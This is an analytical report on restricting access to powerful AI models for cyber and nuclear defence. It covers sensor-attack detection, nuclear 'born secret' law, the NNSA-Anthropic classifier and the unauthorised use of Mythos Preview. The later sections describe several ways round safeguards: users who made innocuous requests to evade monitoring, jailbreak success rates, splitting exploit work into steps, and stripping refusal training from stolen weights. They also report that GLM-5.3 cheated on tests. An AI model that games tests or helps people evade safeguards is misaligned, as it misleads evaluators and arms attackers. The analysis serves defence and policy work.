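The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may be short of inspectors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the commission has lost staff and that the White House's budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were the most experienced. Inspectors need more judgement to apply performance standards than to follow a checklist, and an operator's claim that an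 AI system makes its plant safer would be especially hard to check.

### Looking for attacks in a sodium loop

Plants can also use AI to detect tampering with their sensors. Blakely, Li and colleagues tested this in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025), using data from the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL) at Argonne National Laboratory. METL pumps molten sodium through pipes and test vessels to imitate part of a sodium-cooled reactor.

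The researchers collected readings over several months and chose the 30 days with the fewest gaps. They selected 214 sensors and control settings from 11,899 data points. Instead of attacking METL itself, they altered copies of the recordings to imitate 15 kinds of attack, for example by reporting a false flow rate, replaying old readings to hide a change, or making valves appear to switch on and off. They ran each attack at five strengths, from 1% to 100% of a chosen maximum, against four detection methods, for a total of 300 experiments.

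Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen piece of attack data as more suspicious than a randomly chosen piece of normal data. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | What it looks for | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Sudden shifts in a sensor's average or spread | 0.785 |
| LSTM, a small neural network for sequences | Readings that don't fit the sensor's usual pattern over 25 minutes | 0.636 |
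| Dependency analysis | Pairs of sensors that stop moving together as they normally do | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds data | Sets of readings that it rebuilds badly | 0.580 |

The best of the four methods relied on fairly simple statistics. None of them is a language model, and all are small enough that a plant could probably run them on its own computers, so an operator wouldn't need to join an access programme for this task.

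The detection scores are modest, however. As a rough illustration, if the suspicion scores for normal and attack data follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.785 that raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings would catch only about 11% of attack readings. METL's processed data has one reading every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so the operator would get about 29 false alarms a day. The detector would have many chances to catch an attack that lasts for hours, but operators who see that many false alarms may start ignoring its alerts.

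Some attacks were much easier to detect than others. Those that broke physical laws, such as the normal relation between flow and temperature, scored 0.903 on average, and sudden temperature spikes scored 0.812. Blakely and colleagues call coordinated attacks on several sites the "most detectable", at 0.739, but both of these other types scored higher. The hardest attack to detect, at 0.592, slowly made readings less precise and added noise, so it looked like an ageing sensor. Stronger attacks weren't reliably easier to detect, and in two scenarios they were slightly harder.

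*A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (2025), a longer account by the same group, describes 12 scenarios and 243 experiments but gives the same four averages to three decimal places. Adding 57 experiments would almost certainly have changed at least one average. The order of the methods may still be right, but the exact numbers warrant some caution.

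The results are also weak evidence of how well the detectors would work at other plants. METL has no nuclear core, and it operates on a smaller scale and at lower pressure than a working reactor. American power reactors use water as a coolant, so their normal readings look different. The "several sites" were virtual, created from METL's data. The researchers first tried to simulate and detect attacks on live data, but their system was too slow, so they switched to recordings. A plant would need detectors that work live and are trained on its own readings, including those from start-ups, shutdowns and repairs.

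The group also tried a method based on physics, which checks readings against laws such as the conservation of mass and energy. If the readings show less sodium leaving a pipe than entering it, and there is no leak, at least one reading is false. An attacker would have to change several readings consistently to get past this check. The method can also show why it raised an alarm, which helps an operator decide whether to shut down a plant.

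### Operators without security staff

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and most of them are small. A town's water plant may have two employees, who test the water, repair the pumps and read the meters. Giving them access to a model would do very little, because they don't have time to sort through its findings and may not know which of their devices are connected to the internet.

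A shared security team could do the work for them. If 200 utilities each paid $10,000 a year, they would raise $2 million, enough for perhaps ten specialists and their tools, or one specialist for every 20 utilities. The team could be part of a state association, a large neighbouring utility or a security company. Only the team would need to pass a developer's vetting. Anthropic already lets approved security firms use Mythos for clients.

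The team would probably start with work that doesn't require writing exploits, such as listing each utility's equipment, finding controllers that anyone can reach from the internet, and replacing old remote connections with ones that require a second login step. When a manufacturer announced a flaw, the team could identify the affected utilities, test the fix once on a spare controller, and send them all the same instructions. The team could offer testing as a service once the utilities had fixed the obvious problems.

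Sharing also creates a new danger. If the team can control pumps in 200 towns, a single break-in at its office could give an attacker the same control. The utilities can reduce this risk by sending readings out without accepting commands in return, as nuclear plants do. Utilities that find a hardware diode too expensive can instead use a remote connection that stays off until someone at the plant physically switches it on for a particular job.

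With either arrangement, the team can see an attack but can't stop it remotely. It has to phone someone in the town who knows how to disconnect the controller and run the pumps by hand, possibly in the middle of the night.

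## Nuclear weapons knowledge and the state's reserved access

The United States has vetted people for access to nuclear weapons knowledge since 1946, whereas AI developers began vetting cyber defenders in 2026. An engineer who wants to see a warhead design needs a security clearance and a job that requires the design, and no company can simply buy access. The government can therefore use its existing system to choose which specialists get better AI tools. Its harder problem is that a publicly available model might infer secret information from public sources.

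### Secret from the moment of creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the start, even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government. Most other government secrets begin as ordinary information that an official later classifies.

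Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to injure the United States or benefit a foreign country. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone about to violate the Act.

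Secrecy of this kind can work even though others can discover the same physics themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites a case from 1940, when scientists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing the withheld measurement might have corrected their mistake.

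However, the "born secret" rule is not fully automatic for privately generated information. Under Energy Department rules in the eCFR, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that such information is Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register but need not reveal any details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10*. It is less clear what happens when a private person rediscovers a design that the weapons laboratories already keep secret, because the government could argue that the design was Restricted Data all along.

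### A magazine article in 1979

In February 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* sent the Energy Department an article about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials concluded that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

Howard Morland had written the article from interviews and public sources, so *The Progressive* argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that public facts can become secret when somebody combines them. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that he could not find anywhere in public, and he stressed Morland's skill in picking out relevant facts and asking the right questions. As an example of such skill, Warren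 mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable designs and get the bomb sooner, though he did not regard it as a set of building instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because the work also requires advanced industry and a team of capable scientists. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. He issued a preliminary injunction, which as far as he knew was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

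That comparison would justify suppressing anything with even a remote connection to nuclear war, because it covers only the worst outcomes and not how likely they are. The judge's finding that the article could save a country time is more persuasive, because it concerns probable effects.

In June the magazine asked the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, and Warren refused. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur researcher that covered much of the same ground, which made the injunction pointless after about six months. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed Morland's article. The encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive* describes the government as having "ultimately lost the legal war". No higher court decided whether the Act can make an idea secret when a private person has assembled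 it from public facts.

### If a model derives a secret

Language models make such rediscoveries more likely because they can partly make up for a lack of the skill that Warren emphasised. Energy Department rules in the eCFR also allow classification "by association or compilation", so facts can be classified in combination even if each is public.

Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that the Act would apply to a model that gives out nuclear weapons information, even if the model assembled it from public sources. That seems too confident, since their main precedent is a preliminary injunction in a case that the government abandoned. Their distinction between hosted and open-weight models is more useful. If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets through would be Restricted Data. If the model is open-weight,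 its parameters might be Restricted Data from the moment training encoded the information in them, and nobody could recall them after release.

The law may also leave a developer that tests for danger and publishes the results worse off in court than one that never tested. The government has to show that a developer had reason to believe the information would cause injury, and Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own public warnings about nuclear risks could serve as evidence.

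A private company cannot properly test its model for secret nuclear weapons knowledge by itself. It needs someone who knows the secret to judge whether an answer is right, and an official who confirms the answer reveals a secret to the company. Informal conversations with officials work only for a few large companies, not for smaller developers. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing process that any developer can use.

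The rule about written decisions is also easier to apply to a magazine than to a chatbot. Two senior officials can rule on one article, but they cannot rule on every answer that a popular model gives about nuclear physics, so in practice software has to screen most of them.

### What nuclear defenders want from AI

A covert weapons programme leaves traces in satellite images, shipping records and bank transfers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to find suspicious purchases in such records. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, combining signals from the ground, the air and the sea with traces of radioactivity. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert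 civilian material to weapons, is applying AI to remote monitoring, where software can flag unusual moments in camera footage for a person to examine. Investigators who trace seized material to its source do similar work when they match its composition against records of known samples.

These tasks depend mainly on good data, which governments often do not share, and all but one can be done without a model that will explain how to build a weapon. The exception is assessing what a public model could teach a proliferator, because testers must ask the questions that safeguards should block and know the right answers.

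Detection agencies may need faster adoption of new methods more than they need better models. According to Allison and Herzog, promising methods can go unused for years because of bureaucracy, slow validation, and countries' worries about sovereignty and commercial secrets. Detection has mostly improved in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, while commercial demand keeps improving the general-purpose tools that a proliferator could use.

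They illustrate the danger with a simple model. Proliferators' ability to hide a secret programme starts with a score of 20, and others' ability to detect it starts at 50. Countries attempt such programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year. Almost every attempt fails while detection is clearly ahead, but about nine in ten succeed once concealment is clearly ahead. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with detection improving either at its usual pace or through three large, early upgrades.

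| Early growth of tools that help proliferators | Usual detection | Early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Doubling every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The model in effect counts the years after concealment overtakes detection and multiplies them by about 0.045. In the first row, concealment overtakes usual detection after a little more than six years, which leaves nearly four dangerous years and a result of 0.17. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting scores, which Allison and Herzog chose for plausibility. They present the model as a way to organise the analysis, not as a forecast.

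The comparison between rows is more informative. Early investment in detection nearly removes the risk if proliferators' tools improve slowly, but hardly helps if those tools improve very fast. When Allison and Herzog also assume that weak detection tempts more countries to try, undetected attempts in the fastest case rise to 1.44, and early upgrades reduce them only to 0.90. In that case, the two would rely more on controlling the technology and on reducing countries' reasons to want a bomb.

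Some scholars doubt that AI will help proliferators so much. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery, who suggests that countries may struggle to integrate new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that most countries will have people who know how to use it. That is a fair point about the software, but a country still has to build and run the physical equipment.

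### AI inside the weapons laboratories

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network, where researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that about 15,000 scientists would get access to OpenAI's models and that OpenAI staff with security clearances would review some of the uses. OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. By August, Los Alamos was running the o3 model on Venado for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages.

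OpenAI's ordinary customers could already use o3, so the laboratories' advantage was a copy they could combine with secret data on a secure machine. This kind of reserved access takes nothing away from the public, so it avoids most of the objections to Glasswing.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads and works to stop other countries from getting their own. On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, that is the first with agency-wide authorisation to handle Secret Restricted Data. It connects laboratories, factories and other sites, and will run the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up science with AI. NNSA had earlier asked companies and universities for ideas about classified AI, including "self-improving" models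 for physics and engineering.

NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, explained the haste at a conference reported in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He said the agency had been the leading customer for the most powerful computers for 30 years, because it needs them to simulate nuclear explosions. Companies now invest far more in AI than the government does, so it "can no longer set the pace", and a purchase that takes five to seven years would leave the agency behind. The state's control over who sees weapon designs does not give it a lead in AI.

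NNSA also builds weapons. The Department of Energy's web page *AI* lists the detection of illicit nuclear activities alongside uses of AI that could help NNSA design, make and field new warheads much sooner. Supporters can call all of this defensive because they believe a reliable arsenal deters attack, but other countries may respond to faster American production by building more weapons. Giving the laboratories a model therefore supports more than defense, as does giving one to the NSA.

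Relying on companies also exposes the laboratories to political disputes. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, when President Trump ordered agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department responded by reviewing all its contracts with the company. The department's work with Anthropic included a tool for spotting users who want help with a nuclear weapon, a project that had little to do with the dispute.

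### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes an NNSA official as saying there was a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce dangerous nuclear or radiological information. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get such information out of it.

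NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explains that NNSA kept the list's classification low enough to share it with the company's staff. This largely solved the problem of testing for secrets, because NNSA could tell Anthropic which questions were worrying without revealing the answers. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

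NNSA and Anthropic could not test the classifier on real data, because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. They instead made up prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, based on examples from NNSA. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections. Then they repeated the process. In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

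Those three figures imply that the test contained few harmless prompts. The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of all prompts. Since it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, about 73% of all prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for models' misconduct, finding no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

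### Why a rare danger produces mostly false alarms

Even a very low false-alarm rate causes trouble when hardly any users are malicious. If *p* is the share of conversations that are malicious, *s* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

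Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious and the classifier catches 94.8% of those, as in the test. In a million conversations, it would then catch nine or ten of the ten malicious ones. The number of false alarms depends on *f*.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 1 in about 4,200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in about 1,060 |
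| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in about 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would see more than 100 innocent people for every malicious one. Testers would need to run about 300,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show that the rate is no higher than 0.001%. The assumed share of malicious users is a guess, and if the true share is lower, an even larger majority of the alarms will be false.

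Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, and during a period of conflict in the Middle East it wrongly flagged users who were discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless.

A second check of this kind can help a great deal. Suppose it removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the genuine ones. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would then see ten innocent conversations and eight or nine malicious ones. This assumes that the second system doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which may be too optimistic if the same words trigger both.

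The harm from false alarms also depends on what an alarm triggers. A thousand extra summaries are little burden for a developer, but wrongly blocking a thousand users could shut out many students and reactor engineers. The classifier's false-alarm rate may therefore be low enough for monitoring but too high for automatic bans.

There is less evidence that the classifier catches real threats. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running, triggered it during routine tests. But their prompts were deliberately alarming, whereas a careful proliferator would try to look like a student.

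### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anybody build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal any, and Anthropic's classifier prevents something that could not have happened anyway.

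Keeping secret documents out of the training data does not guarantee that a model cannot reach a secret conclusion. In the *Progressive* case, Warren accepted that Morland had produced Restricted Data by combining public information. Phillips had used only public information for his design. Allison and Herzog also point to research in which models produced new proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms, which makes it less safe to assume that a model can only repeat what it has read.

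Khlaaf still has a good point about reliability. A model can describe a weapon plausibly but get one essential detail wrong, and a user without expertise would not notice. Anthropic justifies the classifier mostly by pointing to the future, saying that developers need to watch for dangerous nuclear knowledge as models become more capable. That is a reasonable ground for a precaution that takes little effort, but it doesn't show that Claude knew anything dangerous in 2025. NNSA's red-teamers are in a much better position to judge, but the public cannot see what they found, so outsiders have to take the need for the classifier largely on trust.

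*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Khlaaf co-wrote for the AI Now Institute, warns of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms that are supposed to power their data centres. The warning is about reactor safety, but it is also a reason not to let developers alone decide which nuclear questions are harmless. NNSA partly addresses this concern by helping to choose the indicators and check the labels.

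### Why cyber defence cannot copy the nuclear system

Very few people need to know how a nuclear weapon works to defend against one, and most of them already have clearances. There are far more cyber defenders, and many have no clearance. If exploits were classified from the moment they were created, the volunteers who maintain FreeBSD might not have been allowed to receive the report about their own software.

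Secrecy about a software flaw should also end once users have installed the patch, because the details can then help other programmers avoid the same mistake. There is no equivalent patch that would make a weapon design harmless. Officials have gradually declassified a good deal of nuclear information, but under the 1954 Act they must first decide that releasing it poses no undue risk, as Mark and Scher explain.

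The need for fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, is also a physical barrier to building a bomb. Producing it usually requires large facilities or gives off emissions that inspectors can detect. Allison and Herzog note that the final work on a weapon can be done in a small laboratory, which is why inspectors have long concentrated on the material. A leaked design is therefore dangerous mainly in the hands of a country that has the material or can make it, whereas anyone with a computer can use a leaked exploit immediately.

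This barrier could weaken. Allison and Herzog warn that AI might also help countries produce the material, and that 3D printing could let them make parts that export controls keep them from buying. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether, if models can reconstruct nuclear secrets for ordinary people, governments should put less effort into restricting information and more into later steps. For nuclear weapons, those steps would include guarding existing material and watching for attempts to make more.

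A commercial developer has reason to adopt a stricter rule for nuclear weapon design than for cybersecurity. Refusing to help any outside customer with weapon design hinders defenders very little, because the people who need the answers work at laboratories that already have them. Defenders would lose much more if the developer refused to write exploits for anyone.

### Software flaws in the arsenal

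Cyber and nuclear secrecy both apply to the computers that help guard, monitor and launch nuclear weapons. Their software can contain flaws like any other, and the owner can repair them. But secrecy keeps out the independent researchers who find many of the flaws in public software, so the owner has to search unusually well. The argument for reserved access is strong here. Cleared staff could use a capable model to search secret code on an isolated network without taking anything away from other defenders.

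A government cannot publish a list of flaws in its launch systems, even after repairing them, because the list would reveal how the systems work. So when officials call such a system secure, outsiders cannot tell whether experts searched it thoroughly and found nothing or hardly searched it at all. The disputed story about Mythos breaking into the NSA's classified systems illustrates this difficulty, since the public has only two conflicting accounts of what the model did.

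Even a suspected flaw could be dangerous in a crisis. A government that fears that an enemy could disable its weapons has a reason to use them early, and one that distrusts its own warning system may mistake a false alarm for an attack or ignore a real one. Each nuclear power therefore benefits if its rivals repair their warning systems. But none will let a rival inspect its code, and a spy agency that finds a flaw in a rival's system will be tempted to keep the flaw secret.

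## Whether restricted capabilities stay out of attackers' hands

An attacker can get a restricted AI capability in four ways: by misusing approved access, stealing the model, getting past the safeguards on a public version, or waiting for another developer to build something as good. Vetting users helps only against the first. So far, other developers' models have done the most to shorten defenders' head start, which began with Mythos Preview, and attackers can download some of those models.

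### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people from a private Discord chat reportedly began using it without permission. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises it. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and information from an earlier breach at another company also helped the group get access. The group had used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published.

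Anthropic said it was investigating a report that a group had gained unauthorized access to its Mythos model through an outside vendor's systems. It had detected no breach beyond those systems and no compromise of its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity requests and asked only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group may also have had access to other Anthropic models.

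Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so outsiders don't know when the group lost access or whether anyone else gained access the same way. The claim that nobody used the model for an attack is still based on Bloomberg's reporting.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the member companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. This leak apparently came from Anthropic's own contractor and not from a Glasswing member, so access at member companies doesn't explain it, though the worry is reasonable for any large programme. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model. He offered no direct evidence that a foreign intelligence agency had used it, although such an agency is certainly more capable than a Discord group.

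Developers can make such leaks rarer by giving contractors only the access their work requires and tying each account to a known person and device. They also need to watch who is using the model, because a filter for dangerous requests would have missed people who asked for websites. A developer that finds intruders on its own servers can cut them off but can't take back what they have already obtained.

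### Stolen and copied models

Using Mythos Preview on a server doesn't give someone a copy of the model. A thief who copied its trained parameters could run it on private computers, where Anthropic could neither monitor it nor switch it off. The thief could probably also undo the model's training to refuse requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says this is often easy for people who have a model's parameters. Nothing in the accounts of the April leak suggests that the group obtained the parameters.

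A developer can protect a restricted model from theft much as it would any valuable secret, by keeping few copies, letting few employees access them, and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. These measures conflict with some defenders' needs. A weapons laboratory that runs the model on its own classified network keeps its data private, but it also creates another copy that could be stolen.

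A competitor can also imitate a model without its parameters, through distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Both supposed originals were publicly available, so copying them would not have required access to a restricted programme. Just Security expects the restriction on Mythos to slow such copying, but not to prevent Chinese companies from catching up.

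There are some signs that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, has limits. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is so far behind American models at writing exploits. This is plausible because a model can learn little from questions the other model refuses to answer. But Z.ai did not rely on distillation alone for its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model also practised finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. American developers cannot prevent this kind of training by restricting who can use their own models.

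### When the public version's safeguards fail

According to Just Security, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations in 2025 and broke into a handful of them. The model carried out much of the campaign autonomously, though with fairly unsophisticated tools. Anthropic exposed the campaign, but doing so would have been much harder if the hackers had run the model on their own computers.

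Safeguards have improved since then, at least on hosted models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques for bypassing safeguards worked against GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never against the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. A model that resists simple techniques may also still be vulnerable to better ones, as a bypass reported in June 2026 suggests.

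CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a different weakness in GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, but none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit step by step. A safeguard like this stops hardly anyone except people who state a harmful purpose. Z.ai cannot fix this weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

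### How quickly competitors catch up

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared the publicly available GPT-5.5 with a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On six shorter exercises that would each take a human expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview always succeeded. GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of them, and also on the sixth after the institute removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

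CAISI found a clearer difference in exploit writing. It gave each model 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and awarded points for each step towards full control. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the points, GPT-5.5 40.7% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. On a broader set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. CAISI had switched off the outer safeguards of the two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

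Anthropic's restriction therefore kept the best available model for writing exploits out of attackers' hands in April. For most other hacking tasks, the restriction could help only while OpenAI's safeguards held, because an attacker who got past them would have had a nearly equal model.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. To estimate their lag, testers usually find the oldest closed model that scores about as well as the open one and compare release dates. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On AISI's 70 short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so the lag was four months. On AISI's longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

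Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured general ability instead. So did the CAISI evaluation described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's separate index for cyber abilities. On the June panel covered by Broadband Breakfast, Daniel Castro gave no method for his estimate.

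| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 6–10 months |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Castro, in Broadband Breakfast | June 2026 | China and the United States | 3–6 months |
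| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry | August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |

The measured estimates are all based on older models that open-weight developers have already matched, so they don't measure how long the newest restricted model will stay ahead. If that model is an unusually large advance, open-weight developers could take longer to match it than any figure in the table. AISI makes the same point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose abilities had jumped well above the earlier trend.

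In July it looked as though the wait might indeed be long. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on the 41 Chrome flaws, and it never gained full control through any of them, whereas the best American models did so through 20 on average, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Yet the same model completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not mind such a low rate. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance, ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

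1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Real networks are harder targets, and a company that notices the first failed attempt can prevent the other nine. But repeated attempts are inexpensive. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much less capable in the simulation.

### What attackers could download by December 2026

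Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the parameters for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. During that time, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%. Axios reports that, among the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better at exploit development.

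On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that openly available models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". If they are right, defenders' head start over anyone who can download a model lasted about five months. That is within Castro's range but shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected.

Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up, since six or seven months before its release, in January or February, Mythos Preview was not yet available outside Anthropic. The two claims may both be partly true, because a model can match another on one test and trail it on a broader index. Each company also has an interest in rating GLM-5.3 highly, Z.ai because it sells the model and Anthropic because the model's arrival supports its warnings. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that tests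 by the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks but also broke instructions in separate evaluations. A model that cheats on tests may be less able than its scores suggest, though the cheating itself is unlikely to deter attackers from using it.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had moved on to Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, so vetted defenders again had better models than attackers could download. By repeating this, a developer can keep its chosen defenders some months ahead, even though every restriction eventually fails. But attackers don't need the best model to do damage. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

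### What access controls cost a defender

Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to investigate its July break-in, which involved OpenAI's models, only because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the tools that hadn't worked.

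Restriction by task caused this failure. It is meant to let a model explain a suspicious program but not write a new one, and it works well enough when the two requests look different. But an investigator has to show the model real attack code, and a strict filter may not reliably distinguish studying that code from improving it. Developers can loosen the filter for approved users, but preventing misuse then depends more on the approval process.

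Identity checks keep out strangers and make it easier to trace misuse to a person, but they are unlikely to stop an insider with real credentials, such as the contractor in April. Their main drawback is delay. A hospital that applies to Anthropic on the morning of an attack may wait days, or weeks if its testers need to write exploits. Hospitals should therefore apply before they need help, but the least prepared ones probably won't.

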